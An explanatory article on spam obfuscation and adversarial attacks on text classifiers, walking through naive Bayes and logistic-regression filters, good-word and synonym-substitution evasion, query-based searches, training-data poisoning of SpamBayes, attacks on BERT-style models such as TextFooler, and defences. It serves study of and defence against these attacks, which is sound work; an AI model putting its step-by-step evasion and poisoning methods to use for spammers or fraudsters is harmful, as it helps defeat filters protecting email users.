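# Spam obfuscation and adversarial attacks on text classifiers

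## How text classifiers work and what counts as an attack

Spam obfuscation means changing an unwanted message so that a filter misreads it while the intended reader still understands it. A spammer may write "fr3e" for "free", paste a few lines of ordinary conversation under an advertisement, or insert invisible characters in an email. Researchers who study the security of machine learning make the same kinds of changes, usually with a program that searches for them, and call them adversarial attacks. Both groups target text classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "spam" or "legitimate" to a text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first attacks on machine-learning spam filters to 2004, nine years before similar work on neural networks that recognise images.

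### From text to score

A classifier works with numbers, so it first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and then converts the tokens into numbers. The oldest method is to count words. The invented spam message "You won a free prize. Click the link to claim it." yields eleven word tokens in lower case and without punctuation. The filter counts how often each word in its vocabulary, a fixed list of the words in its training messages, occurs in the new message. The result is a long row of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Programmers call it a bag of words because it does not record word order, so "prize free a won you" gives the same counts as "You won a free prize."

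A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives rare words more influence. It multiplies a word's share of the text by log(N/n), where N is the total number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In an example from the lecture notes *Text Classification* (2026), a word that makes up a third of one text and occurs in two of three texts gets the value ⅓ · log(3/2). A word that occurs in all three gets zero, because log(3/3) is zero, so words like "the" have no influence.

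Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, set out the next step for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that learn from examples. During training the program goes through messages that people have already labelled and adjusts one weight for each word. A positive weight makes the word evidence of spam, a negative weight evidence against it. For a new message the program multiplies each count x by its weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

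z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

This sum can be any number, so a function called the sigmoid squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The program treats the result as the probability of spam and answers "spam" if it exceeds a threshold, ordinarily 0.5.

Suppose training has produced the weights 1.5 for "free", 1.2 for "prize", 0.8 for "click", 0.6 for "claim", 0.5 for "won" and 0.4 for "link", with zero for the other five words and b = −3. Then z = 5 − 3 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the filter blocks the message. If the sender writes "fr3e", which is outside the vocabulary, the sum loses 1.5 and the score falls to 0.62, so the filter still blocks the message. The sender can instead leave the advertisement unchanged and append "See you at the meeting on Monday." If "meeting" has the weight −1.4 and "Monday" −1.1, the score drops to 0.38 and the message reaches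 the inbox. Researchers call this a good word attack.

### Whole words and word pieces

No list of whole words is complete. Sorensen and Choi write in *Tokenization* that Webster's dictionary has about 470,000 words and that Merriam-Webster added 690 more in September 2023 alone. Senders can also invent misspellings faster than anyone can list them.

Most neural networks for text split words into pieces. One method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in parts; the textbook chapter *Tokenizers* splits "unforeseen" into un + fore + seen. Every string can be broken into pieces, so there are no unknown words. Misspellings can still mislead the network, because "fr3e" may be split into "fr", "3" and "e", which carry little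 of what the network has learned about "free".

The network looks up an embedding, a learned row of numbers, for each token. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and that training places their embeddings close together. A network trained on spam containing "prize" may thus respond to "reward" as well, which a word-counting filter cannot do unless "reward" has its own weight. Many networks also take account of word order, and those with a mechanism called attention compute the numbers for each token partly from the tokens around it. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and many attack papers use as their target, uses attention. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on one another, and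 the top layer again produces a score for each label.

### Errors, attackers and access

A false positive is a legitimate text that the filter blocks, and a false negative is an unwanted text that it lets through. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives. At 0.9 instead of 0.5, the invented filter would deliver a shop's newsletter with a score of 0.7, but it would also deliver the prize message, even without obfuscation. Accuracy, the share of all texts that are labeled correctly, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If 50 messages in 1,000 are spam, a filter that blocks nothing is 95% accurate.

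Attackers can deliberately cause errors at two stages. In an evasion attack, they alter an input, for example by writing "fr3e" for "free", to make a trained classifier mislabel it. In a poisoning attack, they corrupt the data from which the classifier learns, for example by sending messages that they expect the filter's operator to use for training. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning of spam classifiers to 2008. Poisoning can also spoil the filter's decisions on other people's mail, but it requires a way into the training data, whereas evasion requires only the ability to send a message.

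Attacks also differ in how much the attacker can find out about the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals, and could read off from the invented filter that "free" has the largest weight. Defenders study this case mainly to learn how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs, which may be the score or, in the more restrictive case, just the final label. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights.

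A spammer who mails test messages to their own account learns only which ones reach the inbox. To get around this, the attacker can train a substitute classifier, find changes that fool it, and try them on the real one. Researchers used such a substitute to evade the email protection of the security company Proofpoint, according to the same taxonomy.

### The four parts of an attack

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of attacks, each with its own code and its own definition of success. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presented a software library that rebuilds sixteen of them from interchangeable parts. Each attack in the library consists of a goal, a set of allowed changes (called a "transformation"), constraints that the changed text must satisfy, and a search method.

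The goal has a short formal statement. Let x be the original text, f(x) the label that the classifier gives it, and S(x) the set of all texts that the attacker can reach from x by allowed changes without breaking a constraint. If f(x) is correct, the attacker wants to

find x′ in S(x) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), while the true label of x′ is the same as that of x.

Such an x′ is an adversarial example. An attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. When the only labels are "spam" and "legitimate", there is only one wrong label for each message, so the two types of attack are the same.

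The allowed changes fall into four types, and each can apply to characters, words or whole sentences. Every entry in the table starts from "You won a free prize. Click the link to claim it."

| Change | Characters | Words | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | You won a f.ree prize. | You just won a free prize. | You won a free prize. Click the link to claim it. See you at the meeting on Monday. |
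| Deletion | You won a fre prize. | You won a prize. | Click the link to claim it. |
| Swap | You won a fere prize. | You won a prize free. | Click the link to claim it. You won a free prize. |
| Replacement | You won a fr3e prize. | You won a complimentary prize. | A gift is waiting for you. Click the link to claim it. |

The second sentence is unchanged in the character and word columns. Swapping the order of words or sentences does not change the counts in a bag of words, though it may affect a network that uses order. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of attacks that alter individual tokens, found that replacement was by far the most popular type. Attacks in the sentence column are the least explored. Several groups published attacks in 2017 and 2018 that replace a sentence with a paraphrase, although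 Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, wrote that attacks on whole sentences had so far only inserted new ones.

Some entries in the table would be of little use to a spammer. Deleting the first sentence lowers the invented filter's score to 0.23, but the recipient no longer learns what there is to claim. Constraints rule out such results. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts them into four kinds. The changed text may have to keep its meaning ("You lost a free prize" fails), stay grammatical ("You winned a free prize" fails), or overlap closely with the original. Attackers often measure overlap by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The fourth kind, non-suspicion, requires that a reader not suspect tampering.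 "Thou hast won a free prize" keeps the meaning and the grammar but would look odd in an inbox.

The constraints on an attack depend on the situation. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally copied document. They know that someone has altered it and do not care, so the non-suspicion constraint is irrelevant. It does matter for a fraudster who poses as a bank, because the recipient must not become suspicious of the message.

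No program can reliably check that the true label has stayed the same, because such a program would already be a perfect filter. Constraints are imperfect substitutes for that check. Even a change that fully preserves meaning can alter the correct label on some tasks. For example, if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the right answer.

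The search method decides which changes to try and in what order. Half of the sixteen attacks in the *TextAttack* library use a greedy search with word importance ranking. To use this search against the invented filter, the attacker first requests the score of the original message and then the score without each of its eleven words in turn. Removing "free" lowers the score most, to 0.62, and removing "prize" has the next largest effect, lowering it to 0.69. The attacker changes "free" to "fr3e", but the message is still classified as spam. The attacker then changes "prize" to "pr1ze" as well, gets a score of 0.33 and stops, after fourteen queries. An attacker who receives only labels couldn't rank the words this way, because all eleven shortened messages come back as "spam".

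Other methods keep several promising versions at once (beam search) or combine parts of successful ones over many rounds (genetic algorithms). These examine more possibilities and can take far longer. Morris and colleagues cut one test from 1,000 long film reviews to 100 because some attacks needed more than four days for the full set. Real attackers may not use any of these methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector that judges by appearance whether web pages are phishing pages, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector was uncertain about, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used simple cropping, masking and blurring.

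The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that it turns into errors. Many papers instead report the accuracy that remains under attack, which can be converted to a success rate given the accuracy before the attack. In an experiment by Morris and colleagues, a neural network labelled 77.3% of film-review sentences correctly as positive or negative. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, it labelled 2.2% correctly, a success rate of about 97%.

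The success rates of two attacks are comparable only if the attacks work under similar constraints. TextFooler's inventors reported that it succeeded more often than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, but its lead came from looser rules about what counts as a synonym rather than a better search method. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

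### Why text differs from images

Much of the thinking about adversarial examples comes from work on images, and the methods do not carry over directly. A picture is a grid of numbers, each of which an attacker can nudge. In a well-known white-box method, the attacker computes for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the model's error, and then shifts all pixels by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

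η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the error on the picture x with its correct label y, ∇ₓ J is the slope of that error with respect to each pixel, and η is the change to add. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "free" and "complimentary". An attacker can shift the embedding of "free" a little, but the new point generally won't match any word, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Attackers therefore have to change one token into another and check the result, so they need a search, and they limit the number of edits or changed words where image attacks use ε.

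Readers also notice changes in text, such as "fr3e" for "free", while a slight shift in the pixels of a photograph goes unseen. A spelling checker run before the classifier may also undo such changes. The claim by Morris and colleagues that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable seems right for ordinary visible text. The exceptions are invisible characters, which software stores but doesn't display, and, in many fonts, homoglyphs such as the Cyrillic "а", which looks like the Latin "a".

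Changing a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal, but deleting "not" from a film review can turn a complaint into praise. If a classifier then changes its answer, it has made no mistake, so the edit is not a successful attack under the formal definition. Replacing a word with one that has a similar embedding carries the same risk, because embeddings often place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" close together. Morris and colleagues give an example where the meaning is preserved. A BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but after TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence. Both sentences are praise, so this is a genuine adversarial example. Researchers disagree about how often automatic replacements preserve the meaning this well.

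## Spammers against word-counting filters, 2002 to 2008

Early spam filters followed rules that people wrote by hand, such as blocking every message that contains "click". In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that this rule alone would have caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months on such rules and found that the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch without blocking more legitimate messages. He then used a program that derived evidence of spam from word counts, and reported that it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) had already applied this method, called naive Bayes, to spam in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. But it now spread quickly, and in a second article in December 2002, Graham counted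 more than 30 statistical filters.

### How naive Bayes scores a message

A naive Bayes filter compares how probable the words of a message are in spam and in legitimate mail. For a message with the words w₁ to wₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × P(w₁ | spam) / P(w₁ | legitimate) × … × P(wₙ | spam) / P(wₙ | legitimate)

The first ratio on the right is that of spam to legitimate mail overall. Each of the others compares how often one word turns up in the two kinds of mail. Multiplying them is the naive part, because it treats the words as independent of one another, although "claim" is obviously more likely in a message that also contains "prize". In return the program needs only a few counts per word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

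z = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)]

Naive Bayes has the same form as logistic regression, with a constant and one weight per word. It calculates each weight from that word's own counts, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to fit the training messages.

Graham's example is the word "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages (20%) and 3 of 500 legitimate ones (0.6%). The word is therefore 33 times as common in spam, and its weight is ln 33.3, or 3.5. Graham preferred to state this as a probability, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006) = 0.971. A probability p corresponds to the weight ln [p / (1 − p)]. His first filter ignored the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail, kept every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and used only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5. It also counted each occurrence in legitimate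 mail twice, to reduce false positives. It blocked a message if the combined probability exceeded 0.9, which is equivalent to z exceeding ln 9, or 2.20.

In most spam that Graham received, all fifteen words had a probability of .99. He also gave a less typical example with the following fifteen words. The weights are calculated from his probabilities.

| Evidence of spam | Probability | Weight | Evidence against | Probability | Weight |
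|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | 4.60 | shortest | 0.047 | −3.00 |
| promotion | 0.99 | 4.60 | mandatory | 0.047 | −3.00 |
| republic | 0.99 | 4.60 | standardization | 0.073 | −2.53 |
| enter | 0.908 | 2.28 | sorry | 0.082 | −2.41 |
| quality | 0.892 | 2.11 | supported | 0.090 | −2.31 |
| investment | 0.857 | 1.79 | people's | 0.090 | −2.31 |
| valuable | 0.823 | 1.54 | organization | 0.125 | −1.95 |
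| | | | very | 0.148 | −1.75 |

The left side adds up to 21.51 and the right side to −19.28, so z is 2.23 and the combined probability is 0.903, just high enough for the filter to block the message.

Adding the word "perl" would have let the message through. In Graham's mail, the name of this programming language had a spam probability of 0.01 and thus a weight of −4.60. It would have displaced "valuable", the weakest of the fifteen words, and lowered z to 2.23 − 1.54 − 4.60 = −3.91, a spam probability of 2%. Something similar happened by accident when an advertisement reached Graham's inbox because it mentioned "perl", "python" and "morris", the last of which was also the name of a friend of his.

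Graham did not think that spammers could do this on purpose. The most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of their friends and the vocabulary of their work, which a spammer writing to millions of people cannot know. This argument is sound if each user's filter is trained on their own mail, as Graham recommended, but much weaker if an email provider trains a single filter for all its customers.

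### Disguised words

A year later, Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reviewed the tricks that spammers had begun to use against filters like his. Most of these tricks backfired. In his filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" one of .9998, which correspond to weights of 4.2 and 8.5. The disguised word was stronger evidence of spam because people sometimes write "Viagra" in legitimate mail but almost never write "V1agra". Graham noted that the difference would be smaller for most people, since much of his mail was about spam and therefore often contained "Viagra".

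Breaking words up failed for the same reason. A lone "S" in the subject line, as in "S E X", had a spam probability of .9427. Invented sender names also made spam easier to filter. Graham received legitimate mail from many strangers, but so far none had been named Krystal or Louella.

A misspelling helps the spammer only while it is new. Graham's filter gave unknown words a probability of .4, slightly on the innocent side, so it would have lost its evidence the first time "V1agra" appeared, just as the invented filter did with "fr3e". Graham thought a spammer had little chance of being the first to use nearly every misspelling. Lee and Ng (2005) took the opposite view in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, arguing that there are too many ways to disguise a word for any filter to learn them all from examples in a reasonable time. Which view is right depends on how often spammers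 reuse their misspellings, which neither Graham nor Lee and Ng measured.

Filters can also treat the disguise itself as a word to count. John Graham-Cumming described in *Pseudo-words for spam detection in an unmodified Naive Bayesian Text Classifier* how his free filter, POPFile, adds an artificial word to a message when it recognises a disguised "Viagra". The classifier then learns a weight for the disguise, though the method still needs a program that can recognise it. POPFile performed poorly at first, and Graham-Cumming attributed its later accuracy of over 99.8% to these artificial words and to better code for reading emails.

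Lee and Ng tried to recover the intended words before the filter counts anything. Their program assumes that the sender had ordinary words x in mind and disguised them as the characters o that arrive in the email. It searches for the x that maximises

P(x) · P(o | x)

The first factor is large for common words, and the second is large for likely disguises, such as "1" for "l". The program moves letter by letter through a tree of 45,475 dictionary words. At each step it can match the next letter with the next character of the email, stay where it is if the sender inserted a character ("v-i-a-g-r-a"), or skip a letter that the sender left out ("vigra"). The program uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which unobserved steps produce observed results.

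Lee and Ng wrote out the intended text of 160 lines of spam by hand to estimate the probabilities of the disguises. They also gave the program measures of how similar two characters look and sound, so that it could recognize "<" as "c" even if no training line contained that substitution. On 606 new lines the program restored 796 of 849 disguised words, and in a separate trial it decoded 59 of 60 variants of "viagra". It made mistakes in heavily garbled passages, reading "we can guarantee" as "the cuban guarantee". It also altered legitimate words that were missing from its dictionary, changing "caliphate" to "calibrate", though Lee and Ng saw no legitimate word turn into a spam word.

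Speed was the larger obstacle. At 240 characters a second, a 2,000-character email takes more than eight seconds, far too long for a provider that handles millions of emails. Lee, Jeong and Choi, in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, later made the model smaller by merging steps that behave alike. Detecting disguised text without decoding it could take less computation, but a simple classifier that Lee and Ng trained for this classified only 70% of lines correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary mail is also full of typing errors, emoticons and odd web addresses, which can resemble disguised text.

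Graham thought spammers were likely to succeed only if they rewrote their messages in neutral language. Spamming software could insert random words or misspell existing ones, but it could not rewrite a message. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote, and language models can now do it. In 2003 spammers would have had to do the rewriting themselves, and some subjects are hard to describe in neutral words. A mortgage offer, for example, is hard to write without "mortgage" (.9995), "lenders" (.9862) or "refinance" (.9612). Graham expected spam to shrink to a line of harmless text and a link. Most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter then missed already looked like that.

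### Good words

Spammers can also leave suspicious words unchanged and add words that are common in legitimate mail. Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) distinguished four classes of attack. Tokenisation attacks break words up with spaces or layout code, and obfuscation attacks disguise them with substituted letters or encodings. Weak statistical attacks add random material, while strong ones add material that the spammer has some reason to believe the filter will count as legitimate, perhaps because earlier messages with the same words got through.

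Wittel and Wu tested two statistical attacks on a very short spam message advertising an anti-spyware program, adding either random dictionary words or common English words. For each number of added words, they generated 1,000 versions and ran them through two free filters. One was SpamBayes, which classifies messages as spam, legitimate or unsure. With 100 random dictionary words added, it classified 978 versions as unsure and none as legitimate. With 100 common English words, it classified 943 as legitimate. The other, CRM114, which uses sequences of words as well as single words, caught every version. Graham-Cumming, in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted the criticism that the test messages had very few headers, the lines about sender and route on which most such filters rely heavily.

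Lowd and Meek reported the most thorough test of these years in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter, which they called maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages labelled by volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first week of May 2004. They set both thresholds so that the filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users mislabelling their mail. The filters were easier to evade when they blocked only 5% of legitimate mail.

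To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Half of the blocked spam then scores at most 1 above the threshold, so adding any words whose weights total −1 gets that half through. The number of words an attacker needs is 1 divided by the average size of their weights.

In what Lowd and Meek call a passive attack, the attacker gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words will help. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because their average weight was positive. By 2004 so many spammers were padding their messages with random words that such words had become evidence of spam. Wittel and Wu had found that several hundred dictionary words did get a message past SpamBayes, and they suspected that differences in training mail or scoring explained the conflicting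 results. Common English words worked on the Hotmail filters, but the attacker needed about 850 at best, many times the length of a typical advertisement. Words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam were far more effective, and anyone can find them by comparing public collections of the two.

In an active attack, the attacker sends test messages to their own account behind the filter. Lowd and Meek first look for a message that is barely spam, because adding one good word to blatant spam rarely changes its label and so reveals little. With the invented filter, whose constant is −3 and which blocks any message with z above 0, the attacker could start from "See you at the meeting on Monday" (z = −5.5) and the prize advertisement (z = 2). The attacker deletes the words in the legitimate message that do not occur in the advertisement, then adds the advertisement's other words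 one at a time and submits each version. The message still passes with "you", "the", "won", "a" and "free" (z = −1.0), but the filter blocks it once "prize" is added (z = 0.2).

The attacker sees only the labels, but the change of label shows that the last message lies close to the threshold. A single good word can now change that message's label. Adding "meeting", which has a weight of −1.4, gets the message through, whereas the full advertisement would have stayed blocked at z = 0.6 with the same word added. The attacker tries each word in a dictionary this way and keeps those that change the label.

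A longer version of the search finds the strongest good words by adding spam words to the barely-spam message. If "winner" has a weight of 1.1, adding it raises z to 1.3. Adding "meeting" still gets the message through, but adding "Monday", at −1.1, does not, so "meeting" must be stronger. Repeating the comparison with other spam words narrows the list of good words to the strongest.

The table gives the number of added words that gets half of the blocked spam through. Usenet was an early network of discussion groups.

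| Choice of words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | backfires | backfires |
| Most frequent words on Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent in news reports, rare in spam | 112 | 735 |
| Frequent on Usenet, rare in spam | 257 | 149 |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Best good words found by querying | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

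Lowd and Meek found that a passive attack needs 150 words or fewer against either filter, provided the attacker happens to pick the right collection. News reports were the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against logistic regression, while the reverse was true of Usenet, and an attacker without feedback can't tell which filter is in use. Querying the filter removes this uncertainty, and about 30 words then suffice against either one. Whether tens of thousands of queries are worthwhile depends on the campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for a mailing to 10 million people, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

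Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to evade with queries. It missed 31% less spam when nobody was attacking, partly because it put large weights on individual words. Its strongest good word had a rescaled weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so that one word supplied almost two thirds of the score change needed to get spam past the filter. When Lowd and Meek forced logistic regression's weights to be smaller during training, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but still fewer than against naive Bayes.

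A recipient may notice thirty stray words under an advertisement, though spammers later learned to hide them in an email's code. A filter that looks for lists of unrelated words would not help much because, as Lowd and Meek point out, an attacker can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that are rich in the right words. They also considered having the filter give deliberately unreliable answers to an attacker's queries. But the attacker can average out the noise by sending more queries, and the filter would make more mistakes on everyone's mail.

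### Retraining and poisoning

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. They added up to 100 good words to each spam message until it passed the filter. With words from the longer search, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam, and the logistic regression filter blocked almost none. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 further messages in which the spam contained such words, duplicating these messages to give them extra weight. Afterwards both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, whether or not it contained good words.

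The result is only partly reassuring, because the test spam drew on the same list of words as the spam used for retraining. A real spammer who notices that a list has stopped working can query the filter to find a new one. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers find new words.

Retraining also exposes a filter to poisoning, because the filter learns from messages that spammers have written. In February 2006 Graham-Cumming reviewed the published attempts and judged poisoning real but "either impractical or defeatable". His own test, which came two years before the date that Vassilev and colleagues give for the first poisoning of spam classifiers, used a filter that retrained itself on every message it received. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained one made-up word, such as "HLAHEJGE", to dilute the probabilities of real spam words,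 and needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages through. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did much more damage by targeting legitimate mail, as they reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that users would correctly label the attack messages as spam, and filled each one with 90,000 words common on Usenet, so that SpamBayes learned to treat everyday vocabulary as evidence of spam. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Users who lose that much may switch the filter off, which lets all the spam through. The messages were so long that at 2% of the training set they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the other mail together. Nelson and colleagues could detect every such message by measuring how much worse a small trial filter became after learning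 from it. The same check failed against messages designed to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, because the harm shows only when that email arrives.

### Scoring parts of a message separately

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, looked for a defence that works without training on attacked messages. Good words succeed because the filter adds everything into one sum, in which they cancel the bad words. Jorgensen and colleagues divide the message into parts, score each part, and block the message if at least one part looks like spam. For a message with the parts x₁ to xₖ,

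P(legitimate | message) = P(legitimate | x₁) × … × P(legitimate | xₖ)

A single part that is almost certainly spam brings the whole product close to zero, however innocent the rest may be.

The way the message was divided mattered a great deal. The simplest method cuts it in half, on the assumption that spammers add good words at the beginning or the end. The most successful one ignores position and sorts the words by their spam probability into three groups: typical of spam, neutral, and typical of legitimate mail. Any good words a spammer adds go into the last group, where they cannot offset the words in the other two.

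Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on 36,674 emails in chronological order, training the filters on one batch and testing them on the next. They inserted up to 500 good words into half of the spam in each test batch, then compared what share of the spam each filter caught when 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

| Filter | No added words | 500 good words in half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
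| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Because only half of the spam contained good words, these averages understate the attack's effect. If logistic regression still caught nearly all of the unaltered half, it must have caught only about 15% of the altered messages. By the same reasoning, the filter with three groups caught close to 90% of them. The tradeoff was slightly lower accuracy on ordinary mail.

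Jorgensen and colleagues also tried filters that ignored good words. Adding them to spam then had no effect, but the filters never caught more than about three quarters of the spam. Without good words as evidence, they could not separate spam from legitimate mail that contained a few suspicious words.

The defence has limits. Scattering good words throughout the text, three before and three after every six words, reduced the share of spam that the halving method caught from 67% to 51%. In an extreme test, the attacker knew which words the filter used and added all the good ones to every spam message. The filter with three groups then caught 74% of the spam, but with many more false positives, and the ordinary filters caught less than 6%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, though a real spammer is unlikely to know that much. They also confirmed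 that retraining on attacked spam helps ordinary filters as long as spammers keep using the same good words.

### Replacing words with synonyms

Sorting words into groups protects a filter only if the message still contains words typical of spam. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, by Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, had already presented a program in 2007 that replaces those words with less suspicious synonyms. The program leaves no block of added words for a filter to detect. TextFooler later used the same approach against neural networks.

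The attacker needs some knowledge of which words the recipient's filter associates with spam. Karlberger and colleagues argued that most people get much the same spam, so their filters have similar weights. They also found that the vocabulary of spam changes slowly. In three archives from 2006, on average around 80% of one month's 100 most frequent words were among another month's top 100, and about 94% were among its top 200. An attacker can therefore train a substitute filter on public spam and use its word probabilities.

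The substitute was SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, trained on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate messages. For every word with a spam probability above 60%, the program identifies the part of speech and tries to work out which meaning fits the sentence. It then looks the word up in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and takes the synonym or more general term with the lowest spam probability. It can also pick a replacement at random, so that a filter that learns one version of the message does not automatically recognise the next. This yielded an average of 992 versions of a message. Brand names such as "Viagra" have no synonyms, so the program can instead replace a letter, such as "i" with "1".

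Karlberger and colleagues took 100 spam messages from May 2007, removed all headers except the subject line, corrected existing disguises by hand, and sent the messages through SpamAssassin, Gmail and the free filter DSPAM. The table shows how many of the 100 each filter failed to recognise as spam.

| Version | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Least suspicious synonyms | 31 | 53 | 23 |
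| Random synonyms | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Least suspicious synonyms and exchanged letters | 32 | 56 | 23 |

Exchanging letters as well as using synonyms got at most three more messages past a filter than synonyms alone, which fits Graham's observation that filters cope well with misspellings. Synonyms alone more than doubled the number of messages that DSPAM missed, but changed the number by only six or seven for SpamAssassin and six to eight for Gmail.

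Some of the synonyms from WordNet were poor, such as "nexus" for "link" and "locomote" for "go". In one advertisement for a slimming product, "weight loss" became "weight passing". Karlberger and colleagues counted every message that got past a filter, even if it would have puzzled the recipient. They suggested that a spammer could generate several versions and have a person choose the ones that sound natural.

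The difference between the filters comes mainly from links. DSPAM relies largely on the words of a message. SpamAssassin adds up points from many separate tests and marks a message as spam at 5 points or more. Its word-based test contributes between −2.6 and 3.5 points. Rewriting the messages raised the share with the lowest possible word score from 10% to 25% and cut the share with the highest from 30% to 2%. But SpamAssassin also checks links against blocklists of web addresses from earlier spam, and a single listed address sometimes added more than 10 points. Such a message ends up above 7 even with the lowest word score. Karlberger and colleagues thought that Gmail probably worked similarly. Rewording can't get a message past a listed link, so the spammer also has to change the address, either by switching to new ones frequently or by putting the advertised pages on hacked computers.

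## Why evasion continues: incentives and the cost of false alarms, 2004 to 2012

New web addresses, good words and synonyms all take a spammer some effort, which is worthwhile only while the message can still earn more than it costs. The filter's operator faces a trade-off too, because stricter filtering blocks more legitimate mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models both sides' trade-offs as one mathematical game.

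### Filtering as a game

The spammer in this game loses W(x, x′) by changing a message x into x′, and gains ΔU if a message that the filter would have blocked gets through. The operator gains a little from every correct decision and loses from every error, but loses much more from blocking a legitimate message than from delivering spam.

The spammer moves first, against an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The best move is the lowest-cost change that brings the score below the threshold, provided that W(x, x′) is less than ΔU. Suppose each added word costs 1, delivery is worth 20, and the spammer faces the invented filter from the first section. The prize advertisement scores z = 2, and the filter blocks anything above 0. Adding "meeting" (−1.4) and "Monday" (−1.1) lowers the score to −0.5 at a cost of 2, so the spammer adds both.

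Next comes the operator's reply. The operator knows how the spammer chooses changes, and can therefore work out which original messages a spammer would have turned into the one that has just arrived. The new filter adds up the probabilities of all these originals:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

In the example, the altered advertisement scores z = −0.5. It would score 0.9 without "meeting" and 0.6 without "Monday", both above the threshold, so a spammer could have added either word to get the message through. The filter therefore counts the probability of the original advertisement as evidence against the altered one. The ordinary message "See you at the meeting on Monday" scores −5.5. Without "meeting" it would score −4.1, still below the threshold, so a spammer would have had no reason to add the word and the message raises no suspicion.

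Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics discussion list. The spammer could add 20 words, add words totaling 200 characters, or replace 20 words with synonyms from WordNet. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the operator considered blocking a legitimate message 10 or 1,000 times as bad as delivering a spam message.

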